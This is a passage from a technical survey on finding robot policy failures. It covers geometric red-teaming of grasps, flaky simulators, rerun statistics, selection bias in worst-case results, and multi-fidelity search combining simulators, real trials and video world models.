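Grasping and insertion trials only pass or fail, while the drawer task uses a graded measure, the distance the drawer opens. Averaging turns the pass/fail results into a success rate that the search can improve. This requires 6,400 grasp attempts per object, which is practical because the simulator runs the trials in parallel. A full search takes between half an hour and four hours on one graphics processor.

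The next table shows the relative drop in grasping success on the worst shape found, averaged over 22 household objects. The baseline perturbs the handles at random without learning from earlier results.

| Handles chosen by | Random perturbation | Optimization |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling from geometric candidates | 63.3% | 68.4% |
| Vision-language model | 65.1% | 76.3% |

Random perturbation already finds severe failures, so these failures aren't limited to a few rare shapes. Chance also exaggerates all four figures. If 100 shapes each had a true success rate of 50%, the lowest rate measured over 64 trials would typically be about 34%. Trials on real robots show that the effect isn't mainly chance. Two deformed plugs had success rates of 25% and 45% in simulation, and 22.5% and 55% in 40 real attempts each, compared with 90% for the original plug. Deforming a mustard bottle reduced real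 grasping success from 80% to 30%, and deforming a screwdriver reduced it from 90% to 35%.

Research on legged robots also uses other kinds of search. *Generating Diverse Challenging Terrains for Legged Robots Using Quality-Diversity Algorithm* (2025) evolves a collection of terrains that make two-legged and four-legged robots fail in different ways. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (2024), a learned adversary steers a simulated four-legged robot to the edge of some stairs and then makes it fall. None of these studies compares a jump, warped or partitioned Gaussian process with an ordinary one on robot failures, and there appears to be no such comparison for pushing tasks either. The case for using these models in robot testing therefore rests mainly on tests with artificial functions and on the physics of contact.

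### When randomness smooths the margin

A possible reply is that real margins have no cliffs on average. Policies often choose actions at random, and friction, mass and position vary between attempts. If this variation shifts the scenario by a random amount ε, the average margin is

g(x) = E[f(x + ε)]

which can be smooth even if f jumps, as *Same Physics, Different Gradients* (2026) explains. In the five-point example, let ε be normal with a standard deviation of 0.05. The average margin is then 0.95 at x = 0.5, 0.68 at 0.55, 0 at 0.6 and −0.68 at 0.65. A Gaussian process with a moderate length scale can fit this slope.

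But each rollout still returns +1 or −1. At x = 0.55, measuring the average to within a standard error of 0.1 takes 54 rollouts, although the surrogate can reduce that number by pooling results from nearby scenarios. At x = 0.5, ten rollouts have a 79% chance of all passing, in which case they show no slope. Smoothing therefore helps most when the variation is about as wide as the spacing between scenarios and repeated rollouts take little compute, as in the geometric red-teaming experiments.

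Averaging the margin over noisy rollouts can also hide failures. With the same noise, the pocket between 0.42 and 0.45 spreads out, and 6% of rollouts at x = 0.35 now fail, which gives the search some warning of the pocket. But even at the pocket's centre, only 24% of rollouts fail and the average margin is +0.53. A search for negative average margins would find nothing, so the tester has to search for a high failure rate instead.

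To smooth a jump in the safety margin, the random variation must also affect the quantity that causes it. Random friction smooths the jump between holding and slipping, but smoothing the jump between a finger clearing the rim and hitting it would require random positions. If the policy and simulator are both deterministic, the jump stays sharp unless the tester adds noise.

Nogueira and colleagues account for small position errors without running more rollouts. They score a candidate grasp by averaging the expected improvement over a few nearby positions, five when the search has two parameters. They chose the final grasp similarly, by averaging the surrogate's predictions. On the glass, the worst grasp quality under small position errors rose from 0.08 to 0.25, because the search avoided good grasps right beside bad ones. A failure search could use the same average to favour scenarios whose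 close variations also fail. It would then pass over failures confined to small regions, and the average is only as accurate as the surrogate's model of the jump in safety margin.

Softening the contact forces inside the simulator smooths each step of the motion. *Same Physics, Different Gradients* points out that this generally gives a different result from averaging complete rollouts. A soft contact may let a cup creep through the fingers where a hard one would hold it, so the tester has to rerun any failure found with soft contacts using the original contact model.

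## Policies that behave differently on each rollout

So far, each scenario has mostly had a single safety margin, but many robot policies can produce different margins when the same scenario is repeated. An arm may lift a cup nine times and drop it on the tenth. If a search runs each scenario only once, the tester can't tell whether a drop was due to the scenario or to chance.

### Where the randomness comes from

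Some of the randomness comes from the policy. A diffusion policy generates arm movements from random noise, much as a diffusion model generates scenes. A *flow policy* is similar, but uses a learned velocity field to turn the noise into an action. Both normally draw new noise for every decision, so two rollouts that start from the same camera image can soon diverge.

Simulators add randomness too, some of it on purpose. In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin give the examples of a laser scanner that occasionally loses weak points and background drivers who choose their actions at random. Fixing the random seed, the number that starts a random-number generator, can make such effects repeatable. Unintended randomness is harder to control. Parallel tasks may finish in a different order on each run, which may change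 the rounding errors, and some code may read the computer's clock instead of simulated time. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) likewise separates randomness in the algorithm from variability in the infrastructure that runs it.

In tests on a real robot, the operator may put the cup back 3 mm from where it stood before. Daylight, motor temperature and gripper wear also change between attempts. Liao and colleagues assume nearly deterministic behaviour in their real-arm tests, but a tester should check this assumption with a few repeats before relying on single rollouts.

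### What the search should look for

Let ω stand for everything random in a rollout, so that the margin becomes f(x, ω). Each scenario then has a *failure probability*:

p(x) = P(f(x, ω) < 0)

*LIBERO-PRO* (2025), a benchmark for vision-language-action models, likewise defines success in a fixed environment as a probability over the trajectories the policy produces there.

The tester has to choose which measure of failure to search for. In scene A, the arm always passes the glass slightly too closely, with a margin of −0.2 cm. In scene B, the margin is +4 cm nine times out of ten and −6 cm the tenth time. A search for the highest failure probability would return A (100% against 10%), as would a search for the lowest average margin (−0.2 cm against +3 cm). A search for the lowest 5% quantile, the margin that only 5% of rollouts fall below, would return B. The tester can also search for every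 scene with a failure probability above a threshold such as 30%, which would include A but not B.

Low quantiles suit requirements where a rare accident would be very serious, but they take many rollouts to estimate. A tester needs 59 rollouts of one scenario for a 95% chance of seeing at least one outcome from its worst 5%.

### Telling a weak scenario from bad luck

Suppose a policy fails 5% of the time in every scenario, regardless of the cup's position or the lighting. A tester who runs 200 scenarios once each will see about 10 failures. Which scenarios fail is a matter of chance, but a report might still list them as "failure scenes", and a developer might spend a week looking for what they have in common.

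Reruns can sort this out. The tester runs each of the ten candidates 10 more times and keeps those with at least 3 failures. The chance of passing this test depends on the true failure probability:

| True failure probability | Chance of at least 3 failures in 10 reruns |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.2% |
| 10% | 7% |
| 20% | 32% |
| 30% | 62% |
| 60% | 98.8% |

The test distinguishes scenarios that fail 5% of the time from those that fail 60% of the time, with an error rate of about 1% in each direction, but a scenario that fails 20% or 30% of the time may or may not pass. With ten candidates that each fail 5% of the time, the chance that at least one passes is 11%.

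Only failures in the reruns should count toward the three. If the tester includes the original failure, a scenario that fails 5% of the time has to fail only twice more, and it meets the threshold 8.6% of the time. The tester can stop after the third failure or the eighth successful rerun, because the verdict can no longer change. With this rule, a scenario that fails 60% of the time takes about 5 reruns on average, and one that fails 5% of the time takes about 8.4.

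### Surrogates for noisy outcomes

The simplest change to a Gaussian process is a constant noise variance η², added to the diagonal of K. For a scenario with r rollouts, an average margin ȳ and no other data nearby, the posterior mean is

μ = m + (ȳ − m) × σ² / (σ² + η²/r)

In one example, the prior mean, prior standard deviation and noise standard deviation are all 0.5 cm. After one rollout with a margin of −0.6 cm, the model predicts an average margin of −0.05 ± 0.35 cm. After ten rollouts averaging −0.6 cm, it predicts −0.50 ± 0.15 cm. A noise-free model would predict exactly −0.6 cm after the first rollout.

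The standard deviation s now describes uncertainty about the *average* margin. To predict whether the next rollout will fail, the tester has to add the noise back:

P(next rollout fails) = Φ(−μ / √(s² + η²))

After the ten rollouts, the model's predicted probability that the average margin is negative is more than 99.9%, but its predicted probability that the next rollout will fail is only 83%.

A constant noise level is a poor description when some scenes are more erratic than others. Suppose two scenes both have an average margin of +1 cm, but the noise is 0.3 cm in one and 1.5 cm in the other. Their failure probabilities are 0.04% and 25%, but a model with one shared noise level of about 1.1 cm gives both 18%. A better model lets the noise vary by scenario, usually with a second Gaussian process for the logarithm of the noise variance. This second process needs repeated rollouts in at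 least some scenarios, because otherwise noise is hard to distinguish from a margin that changes quickly with x.

Both models assume normally distributed noise, but contact often violates this assumption. Suppose a grasp holds 80% of the time with a margin of +5 cm and slips 20% of the time with a margin of −10 cm. The margin then has a mean of +2 cm and a standard deviation of 6 cm. Under a normal distribution with those values, the failure probability would be 37% instead of 20%.

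A *binomial likelihood* avoids the problem by using only the number of failures k in r rollouts:

P(k | x) = C(r, k) p(x)ᵏ (1 − p(x))ʳ⁻ᵏ, with p(x) = Φ(g(x))

Here C(r, k) is the number of ways to choose k rollouts out of r, and g is a hidden function modelled by a Gaussian process. The function Φ keeps the probability between 0 and 1. As with single pass/fail labels, the predictions must be approximated. They also account for the uncertainty that remains after a few repeats. For example, with 3 failures in 10 rollouts and no nearby data, a uniform prior on p gives a 95% interval from 11% to 61%.

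### New scenarios or repeats

Running every scenario ten times is usually wasteful. Suppose 5% of scenarios are weak and fail 60% of the time, while the rest fail 5% of the time. If the tester runs 200 scenarios once and reruns only the failures ten times each, the reruns will include about 6 of the 10 weak scenarios and 9.5 of the others. This takes about 355 rollouts and confirms 5.9 weak scenarios, with 0.1 false ones. Running every scenario ten times would test only 35 scenarios with the same number of rollouts and confirm fewer than two weak ones.

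The first pass still misses four of the ten weak scenarios. A surrogate can recover some of these, because when several neighbouring scenarios fail, it predicts a higher failure probability for the whole neighbourhood, including a scenario that happened to pass.

A rollout very close to x gives the surrogate almost as much information as a repeat at x, and it also shows how the margin changes. Exact repeats are useful when the tester wants to confirm a candidate, estimate the noise level, or test near a point where the margin may change abruptly between neighbouring scenarios. They help little when noise is small. If the model's standard deviation at a scenario is 0.44 cm and the noise is 0.1 cm, one rollout lowers the standard deviation to 0.10 cm, and the next rollout is more useful at another scenario. If the noise is 1 cm, even ten rollouts lower it only to 0.26 cm.

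Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, use classifiers to decide how many times to rerun a driving test. After the first run, one classifier predicts from the scenario and its result whether the margins will vary. The search keeps rerunning the test while the prediction is yes, up to ten runs. On three driving setups, 1,000 tests took between 3,631 and 4,420 simulations instead of 10,000. The lowest margins found were between those from running every test once and those from running every test ten times.

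If a tester doesn't yet know how noisy a simulator is, Osikowicz and colleagues recommend running at least 30 random scenarios 10 times each before the main experiment. At five minutes per run, those 300 or more runs take at least 25 hours, which is a lot if the search itself has a budget of 200 rollouts.

### What fixed seeds change

Fixing the random seed makes the margin a single number again, but the search then looks for scenarios that fail under one particular sequence of random draws. In the example with a 5% failure rate everywhere, about 10 of 200 scenarios would still fail on average. Each would fail again in all ten reruns with the same seed, so all of these false candidates would pass the test. Confirmation reruns therefore need fresh seeds.

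The policy can produce any failure found with a fixed seed, and a repeatable failure is much easier to debug, but testing with one seed doesn't show how often the failure occurs. Some seeds may also give better results than others across many scenes. *You've Got a Golden Ticket* (2026) proposes that a diffusion or flow policy can earn a higher average reward if one well-chosen noise vector replaces the random draws. If so, a test under fixed noise may make the policy look better or worse than it will be on the robot. *Understanding the Impact of Geometric Foundation Models on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lists leaving random seeds untuned as one of the conditions for rigorous conclusions.

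Fixed seeds don't guarantee repeatable rollouts. *WorldToken* (2026) evaluated 50 robot policies three times each on the same 1,150 episodes with the same seeds. The gap between a policy's highest and lowest success rates had a median of 1.39 percentage points and a maximum of 4.09.

### Flaky driving simulators

Software engineers call a test *flaky* if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails when nothing has changed. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) found that 1% to 5% of its driving tests were flaky and discarded them. Amini and colleagues measured the problem more systematically in two simulators, CARLA and BeamNG. They fixed the random seeds they could control, ran 1,000 random tests ten times each (100 tests for TransFuser, which was slow), and counted the tests with mixed results.

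| Setup | Staying in lane | Distance to other vehicles | Distance to static objects | Reaching the destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, simple controller | 6% | 7% | 16% | 4% |
| CARLA, Pylot | 1% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| CARLA, TransFuser | 40% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| BeamNG, built-in driver | 67% | 74% | 33% | 23% |
| BeamNG, empty single-lane road | 1% | not tested | not tested | not tested |

The BeamNG rows use the same simulator and driver, so the traffic and more complex scenes probably account for much of the difference between them. Ten runs also miss some flaky tests, because a scenario with a 5% failure probability passes all ten about 60% of the time.

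Two of the researchers watched videos of 40 flaky CARLA tests, and most of the variation looked realistic. In one test, the street disappeared under the car, which is a simulator fault. In 11, a vehicle became unstable, for example by spinning on the spot. The other 28 showed ordinary differences, such as a car that hit another vehicle in some runs and missed it in others. Discarding flaky tests would therefore also discard tests that reveal real weaknesses.

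Amini and colleagues then compared random searches that ran each test once with random searches that ran each test ten times and kept the worst result. For lane keeping in BeamNG, 240 of 1,000 tests failed with single runs and 669 failed with ten. But the ten-run search used ten times as many simulations, so single runs found more failing tests per simulation. The figures for CARLA's simple controller are hard to interpret. With ten runs, 645 tests violated the distance to other vehicles, and judging by the table above, only about 66 of them would give mixed results. Single runs should therefore have found well over 500 such failures, but they found none.

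In newer tests, Osikowicz and colleagues ran TransFuser++, a strong driving model, ten times on each of 220 standard CARLA scenarios, and 96 scenarios (43.6%) gave varying results. They also counted a scenario as flaky if the number of violations changed, for example from one collision to two, so this rate isn't directly comparable with those in the table. In one scenario, a neighbouring car sometimes pulled ahead and cut in, causing a severe crash, and sometimes stayed behind and caused a light one. In 217 of the 220 scenarios, repeated runs diverged within the first few simulation steps, which suggests that the cause is how CARLA sets up a scene. In a second simulator, MetaDrive, with a different driving model, only 3 of 1,000 scenarios were flaky.

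*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) suggests running each test in more than one simulator, on the idea that results are more reliable where the simulators agree. This can expose faults specific to one simulator, but if each simulator runs the test only once, the results may agree by chance.

### Repeated tests of robot policies

Studies of vision-language-action models mostly report how much average success rates vary between evaluations, which reveals little about individual scenarios. For example, *PINT* (2026) evaluated one trained model three times, with 5,000 rollouts each time, on the hard version of RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated manipulation benchmark with 50 tasks. The success rates were 15.08%, 15.52% and 15.86%, a standard deviation of 0.39 points. If every rollout succeeded independently with a probability of 15.5%, the expected standard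 deviation would be 0.51 points. The average could therefore be this steady even if the outcome in each scenario were completely unpredictable.

The spread of results across seeds depends on what the seeds vary. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026), three seeds vary the simulator's resets, the order of tasks and the policy's sampling, but the test configurations stay the same. The reported spread therefore doesn't include uncertainty from the choice of configurations.

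*Beyond Visual Quality* (2026) uses a design better suited to failure search. It restarts 720 simulated task-scene pairs from the same initial state, changing only the policy's seed, and counts a scene as solved if at least one of K attempts succeeds. A failure search could instead count scenes with at least one failure, but that count would depend strongly on K. If every scene had a 5% chance of failure per attempt, 5% of scenes would be counted at K = 1 and about 40% at K = 10.

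*From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) tested several policies on a real low-cost arm and repeated some of the tests. Diffusion Policy was the least repeatable, both between models trained from different seeds and between runs. The study found no detectable difference between separately trained π0.5 models, with 98 successes in 150 attempts (65%) for one training seed and 32 in 50 (64%) for another. Each training seed produces a different policy, so p(x) for the policy under test shouldn't include variation between training seeds.

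### Why the worst result looks too bad

Even a careful search overstates the severity of its worst finding. Suppose 200 scenarios all have an average margin of +1 cm, with a noise standard deviation of 1 cm. If each scenario is run once, the lowest result will be about −1.75 cm. A tester who reports that number as the scenario's severity is off by 2.75 cm, because the search selected the rollout with the most unfavorable noise. The error grows with the number of scenarios.

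The same happens with failure rates. If 200 scenarios each have a 5% failure probability and each gets ten rollouts, there is a 90% chance that at least one scenario fails three or more times. The tester would then report a failure rate of 30% or higher for a scenario whose true rate is 5%.

When scenarios differ in average margin, the worst result is partly due to a harder scenario and partly to bad luck. If average margins vary around +1 cm with a standard deviation of 0.5 cm, and the noise stays at 1 cm, the lowest single result is about −2.1 cm, but the scenario that produced it has an expected average margin of +0.4 cm. A Gaussian process with the right noise level corrects for the luck, so its predicted mean is a better guide to a scenario's average margin than the raw result. If the fitted noise is too low, the correction is too small.

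It is more reliable to run the chosen scenario again with fresh seeds and report only the new rollouts. For a scenario with a 60% failure probability, 20 fresh rollouts give a standard error of 11 percentage points. The ten reruns from the earlier test can't be used for this estimate, because the tester used them to select the scenario. If a scenario has a true failure probability of 20% and passes that test, its average failure rate in those ten reruns is 35%. If the tester confirms ten scenarios and again reports only the worst one, part of the bias returns.

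A replication in *Beyond Single-Axis Testing* (2026) shows a similar effect in published results. The paper measures how combinations of scene changes affect vision-language-action models. For π0.5, the original estimate of one interaction was −7.00 points (95% confidence interval −13.50 to −0.50), but an independent repeat gave −3.00. SmolVLA's +5.50-point effect also became statistically indistinguishable from zero, while the larger effects replicated.

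## Combining cheap simulators, detailed physics and real trials

A tester can often run the same scenario in several ways. For the cup scene, a simplified simulator might take 15 seconds, while a trial on the real arm might take five minutes because someone has to reset the table. *Fidelity* is how closely each option reproduces the system of interest, and a higher-fidelity run usually takes longer. *Multi-fidelity* Bayesian optimization uses the results of fast runs to choose which scenarios to test with slower, higher-fidelity ones.

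### A scaled margin plus a correction

The standard model for two levels is

f_H(x) = η f_L(x) + δ(x)

Here f_L is the safety margin in the low-fidelity simulator and f_H is the margin at the high-fidelity level. The number η scales f_L, and the correction δ has its own Gaussian process. If the low-fidelity simulator always overestimates the clearance by 0.5 cm, η is 1 and δ is −0.5 cm everywhere. δ can also vary, for example when the simulated friction is accurate for light cups but too favorable for heavy ones. The tester estimates η and δ by running some scenarios at both levels.

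The model treats f_L and δ as independent, with standard deviations σ_L and σ_δ. The correlation between the levels is then

ρ = η σ_L / √(η² σ_L² + σ_δ²)

Suppose the low-fidelity margin has a prior of 1 ± 1 cm, the scale factor η is 0.9 and the correction is 0.1 ± 0.44 cm. The high-fidelity margin then also has a prior of 1 ± 1 cm, so the chance of failure is 16%, and the correlation ρ between the two margins is 0.9. If a low-fidelity run returns −0.5 cm, the predicted high-fidelity margin is 0.9 × (−0.5) + 0.1 = −0.35 cm, ± 0.44 cm, and the chance of failure rises to 79%. If the run returns +1.5 cm instead, the chance falls to 0.04%.

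Jumps in the margin make the correction hard to learn. Suppose the cheap simulator in the earlier gripper example grips slightly too well, so that its cup slips at friction coefficients below 0.25 instead of 0.294. The correction is then −15 cm between these two values, the full drop in the lift margin, and zero everywhere else. A few paired runs will probably miss that range. If the tester uses the friction reserve as the margin instead, the correction is a constant −0.44 N, which the tester can measure with a single pair of runs.

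### Choosing a scenario and a level together

The acquisition function now scores every combination of scenario x and level i, and divides the value of the run by its cost λᵢ:

score(x, i) = αᵢ(x) / λᵢ

Many of the earlier rules can supply the value αᵢ. *Falsification of Learning-Based Controllers through Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization* (Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri, 2022) uses *entropy search*, which measures how much a run is expected to reduce the uncertainty about which scenario has the lowest margin at the highest fidelity.

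Suppose that, for a single scenario, a high-fidelity run uses 20 units of the budget and removes all uncertainty (measured as variance) about the high-fidelity margin. A low-fidelity run uses 1 unit and removes a fraction ρ² of that variance, where ρ is the correlation between the two margins. At a correlation of 0.9, the low-fidelity run removes 81% of the variance for one unit, while the high-fidelity run removes 5% per unit. The low-fidelity run removes more variance per unit as long as ρ² is above 1/20, or ρ is above about 0.22. If the high-fidelity run used only five times as much of the budget as the low-fidelity run, the threshold for ρ would be about 0.45.

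This score measures only the benefit of the next run. After the cheap run, an expensive run would remove the remaining 19% of the variance, which is less than 1% per unit. The search will usually pick a cheap run in another scenario instead, and may rarely use the expensive level. A tester who needs the expensive result anyway gains little from a weakly correlated simulator. At ρ = 0.3, the cheap run passes the threshold but removes only 9% of the variance, and running both levels takes 21 units instead of 20.

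### Multi-fidelity search on simulated control tasks

An early proposal to apply this idea to falsification came from Arizona State University, where researchers also developed the restarting search SOAR. In *Falsification of cyber-physical systems through multi-fidelity stochastic optimization*, Inanlouganji, Yaghoubi and colleagues (2019) extended a Bayesian optimizer to use several models of different complexity and accuracy, aiming to falsify slow simulation models with the help of simpler and much faster ones. Their talk abstract gives no results.

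In 2022, Shahrooei and colleagues tested a two-level search on three standard tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, driving the Mountain Car and landing a spacecraft. They made the low-fidelity simulator by either adding noise to the state or rounding it to two decimal places. They treated a high-fidelity run as using five times the resources of a low-fidelity run. They gave each search 25 to 35 runs and repeated it with 15 random seeds. The table compares the two-level search with ordinary Bayesian optimization on the high-fidelity simulator and with random sampling.

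| | Cart-pole | Mountain Car | Lunar lander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario parameters | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Fewer high-fidelity runs, noise version | 20% | 24% | 23% |
| Fewer high-fidelity runs, rounding version | 10% | 12% | 20% |
| Lowest margin, noise version | −0.102 | −0.054 | −0.362 |
| Lowest margin, rounding version | −0.102 | −0.054 | −0.492 |
| Lowest margin, high fidelity only | −0.099 | −0.051 | −0.551 |
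| Lowest margin, random sampling | −0.098 | −0.042 | −0.291 |

The two-level search found more failures than random sampling on all three tasks, and the rounding version found the most, though the paper plots the counts without listing them. But replacing 10% to 24% of the runs with runs that take a fifth as long reduces total simulation time by only 8% to 19%. That ratio is also artificial, because rounding a state doesn't make a simulation five times faster.

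Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri (2024), in *Optimizing Falsification for Learning-Based Control Systems*, extended the method to three levels and five tasks, keeping the cart-pole and the lander and adding highway driving, merging and navigating a roundabout. They calculated each cost ratio by multiplying the ratio of running times by the similarity of the trajectories. A simulator that is ten times faster with a similarity of 0.5 therefore counts as only five times faster. This discourages the search from using inaccurate simulators, but it also means that the reported savings don't measure time alone.

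The researchers ran 750 tests of 200 runs each and checked every low- or middle-fidelity failure at high fidelity. The table's last column compares the simulation effort per confirmed failure with that of ordinary Bayesian optimization on the high-fidelity simulator. It gives a range across the two-level and three-level versions because the paper's figures and discussion conflict about which one reduced it more on cart-pole and merging.

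| Task | Cost of a high-fidelity run, in low-fidelity runs | High-fidelity share of runs, two levels | High-fidelity share, three levels | Saving per confirmed failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 20.8 | 23% | 23% | 32–50% |
| Lunar lander | 4.5 | 27% | 29% | 65–69% |
| Highway | 14.5 | 11% | 9% | 18–26% |
| Merging | 2.6 | 8% | 50% | 3–58% |
| Roundabout | 27.2 | 13% | 14% | 61–70% |

The small saving on merging is probably for the three-level version, which made half of its runs at high fidelity. The middle simulator needed almost as much computation as the best one, so using it saved little.

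Despite these savings, the multi-fidelity search found fewer confirmed failures in 200 runs than high-fidelity Bayesian optimization on every task except the lander. On the highway, 200 runs of the two-level search took about 17% as much computation as 200 high-fidelity runs. It used 26% less computation per failure, which implies that it found only about 23% as many failures. The trust-region method TuRBO, run only at high fidelity, found the most failures on cart-pole, the highway and merging. It used more computation per failure than the multi-fidelity searches, except on the highway, where it used less than the three-level version.

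The low-fidelity versions in this study are also easier tasks rather than cruder simulations of the same task. The cart-pole version pushes the cart with half the force, and the roundabout version has more polite drivers. The listed settings don't explain why more polite drivers would cut the computation per run by a factor of 27. The results support the general idea that a related test needing less computation can guide the search, but they are weak evidence about pairing a simplified contact model with a detailed one, or a simulator with a robot.

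### The real robot as the top level

The same model works when f_H comes from a physical trial. Shahrooei and colleagues describe how Marco and colleagues tuned a controller in 2017 by combining simulations with physical experiments, using an acquisition function that balanced the effort of each evaluation against its accuracy. The effort values were fixed in advance, and a poor estimate of them can lead the search to use the wrong fidelity level.

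A real robot's margin includes more noise than a simulator's, which limits the correlation between single runs. Suppose the average margins in simulation and on the robot agree perfectly, but half the variance of a single run in each comes from chance. The correlation between one simulated run and one real run is then 0.5. Averaging 20 simulated runs raises it to 0.69 by removing most of the chance variation in the simulated margin.

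Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) used this kind of averaging in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*. They built 3D models of about 120 objects, most of them toy kitchen items, and paired every real starting position with 20 simulated ones inside a 2 cm square around it. They wanted to estimate a policy's average score rather than find its failures, so they needed only an average correction. For example, if the simulator predicts an average score of 0.8 over hundreds of objects, and real scores average 0.1 lower than simulated ones on the paired objects, the estimate is 0.7. With 60 paired objects, this method needed 20% to 25% fewer real trials than real testing alone would need for the same precision.

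### How well simulations predict real outcomes

The correlation ρ in the two-level model is measured across scenarios for one policy. Badithela and colleagues measured it for two policies that pick up an object and put it down elsewhere. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measured it for a car and a four-legged robot. The last column gives ρ², the share of variance that one cheap run removes in the earlier example.

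| Test | What one pair compares | Correlation | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car at intersections, distance to the nearest vehicle | a recorded drive and its reconstruction | 0.995 | 99% |
| Diffusion policy | an object, averaged over five positions | 0.72 | 52% |
| π0, four positions | an object in one position | 0.59 | 35% |
| Four-legged robot, error in following a commanded velocity | one commanded velocity | 0.07 | 0.5% |
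| π0, three easier positions | an object in one position | −0.05 | 0.3% |

If a more demanding run took 20 times the resources of a simpler one, the simpler runs wouldn't be worth using in the last two tests. In the π0 results, the simulator correctly predicted that the fourth position would be difficult, but removing that position left almost no correlation. A search could use such a simulator to find a difficult region, but not to pick out the failing objects among the easier positions.

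The driving result is hard to transfer to failure search because the simulator reconstructs scenes that a car has already recorded, while a search needs predictions for scenes nobody has driven through.

A learned mapping can help when the raw correlation is low. Luo and colleagues trained a small network to predict the four-legged robot's real error from the simulated error and the commanded velocity, which raised the correlation from 0.07 to 0.62. Some of that gain may come from the commanded velocity alone, which a surrogate could use without any simulation. Training also used 50 of the 200 pairs, so the variance of the final estimate was only about 6% lower than with real trials alone.

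### Video world models as a cheap level

A video world model predicts the next camera images from the current images and the robot's actions. The tester can run the policy itself on the predicted images, without building 3D models of the objects, whereas DreamTest generates episodes with an imitation of the policy.

The studies in the next table report close agreement between predicted and real success rates. *WorldComposer* (2026) uses generated simulation scenes. *RoboWorld* (2026), *Physical Canvas* (2026) and *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) use video or video-and-touch world models.

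| Study | What one point represents | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| *RoboWorld* | one of eight policies | 0.989 |
| *WorldComposer* | a policy at one level of generalization | 0.91 |
| *Physical Canvas* | a policy on a batch of 20 scenes | 0.885 |
| *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* | one type of scene change, for one policy | 0.86 |

None of these figures can substitute for ρ. Suppose policy A fails in 10% of scenes and policy B in 40%, both in the world model and in reality, but the scenes that fail in the model are unrelated to those that fail in reality. The success rates match, yet a scene in which A fails in the model has the same 10% chance of a real failure as any other. The Veo result comes closest to what a search needs because it compares conditions for a single policy. Veo correctly ranked new objects as the hardest change, followed by new backgrounds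 and then added distractors, but this ranking covers broad types of change, not individual scenes.

World models also make errors that matter more for finding failures than for estimating average success. In *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025), the generated video reproduced arm movements well, but realistic contact with objects remained difficult. The baseline models in *DreamTrue* (2026) showed tasks as completed after the robot had missed its grasp. Extra training reduced the average error in predicted success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, measured against a simulator. Both models in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made tasks easier than they were in reality. The Veo system instead predicted success rates below the real ones.

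*WorldFailBench* tests seven world models directly at the border between success and failure. Each test uses two nearby scenes, where a policy's success rate in a reference simulator is lower in one than in the other, and checks whether the world model reproduces the drop. On the bimanual RoboTwin tasks, 95.2% of the models' responses understated the change. The two-level model can correct some of these errors. If the predicted success rate always drops by 20 points where the true one drops by 60, setting η to 3 fixes the error. But if the world model predicts no drop, scaling doesn't help, and δ has to supply the whole drop using higher-fidelity runs.

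Agreement can also be worse during a search than in a benchmark. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a world model tuned on familiar policies may misrank a policy that visits new states or exploits a flaw in the model. A failure search looks for unusual scenes, so it is likely to run into such flaws.

World models are still useful for suggesting what to test. The Veo researchers edited hazards into images of a tabletop, ran the policies in the generated video and reproduced examples of unsafe behaviour on the real robot. The videos also showed that one policy failed with unfamiliar objects because it reached for familiar ones, such as a banana when it was told to put a pink brush in a bowl.

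*RoboWorld* used 100 hours on a high-end graphics processor to repeat a real-robot benchmark for eight policies. This is cheap compared with operating robots, but a conventional simulator may be cheaper.

### Hidden failures and false alarms

The main danger of a cheap level is a *hidden failure*, a scenario that passes in the cheap simulator but fails at the expensive level. If the levels agree on the first ten pairs, the fitted correction will be small and have little uncertainty. A comfortable pass in the cheap simulator then lowers the predicted chance of failure almost to zero, as in the 0.04% example, and the search is unlikely to try that scenario again. A *false alarm* is a failure that exists only in the cheap simulator. It wastes expensive runs but doesn't leave a weakness undiscovered.

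The simplest way to catch failures that the fast simulator misses is to reserve some detailed simulations or real trials for scenarios chosen at random, without using the fast simulator. Thirty such runs have a 60% chance of hitting a region of missed failures that covers 3% of the scenarios, and a 26% chance if it covers 1%. Random choice matters because runs chosen to confirm the fast simulator's failures only test scenarios where it already predicts failure.

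A search can also look for places where the simulator is wrong. Badithela and colleagues suggest, as future work, concentrating real trials where simulated and real results differ most. In the two-level model, this means favouring scenarios where the correction δ is large or uncertain. Its length scale must then be short enough to leave some uncertainty between the pairs. This design still depends on the first few pairs to reveal a gap, so it works best alongside randomly chosen high-fidelity runs.

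A simulator and a real robot can have the same success rate but fail for different reasons. *Measuring Asset and Scene Reconstruction Effects in Real-to-Sim Robot Evaluation* (2026) therefore also compares the stage at which trials stop. If 60% of real trials stop at the grasp and 40% at placement, and the simulator reverses these shares, the disagreement is 20%. The study compares 20 simulated and 20 real scores in each test condition and counts them as consistent if the 95% interval for their difference includes zero. For pass/fail scores near 50%, a gap of 30 percentage points could still meet that standard, so this check can miss a large error.

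Checking candidate failures at high fidelity catches false alarms. In the 2024 tests by Shahrooei and colleagues, multi-fidelity searches had a higher share of reported failures that proved real than searches using only the lower-fidelity simulators. The share was about 26% higher on cart-pole, 30% higher on the lander and 12% higher on the highway. After each rejected candidate, the tester should add the high-fidelity result to the model, so that the correction rises nearby and the search stops proposing the same false alarm.

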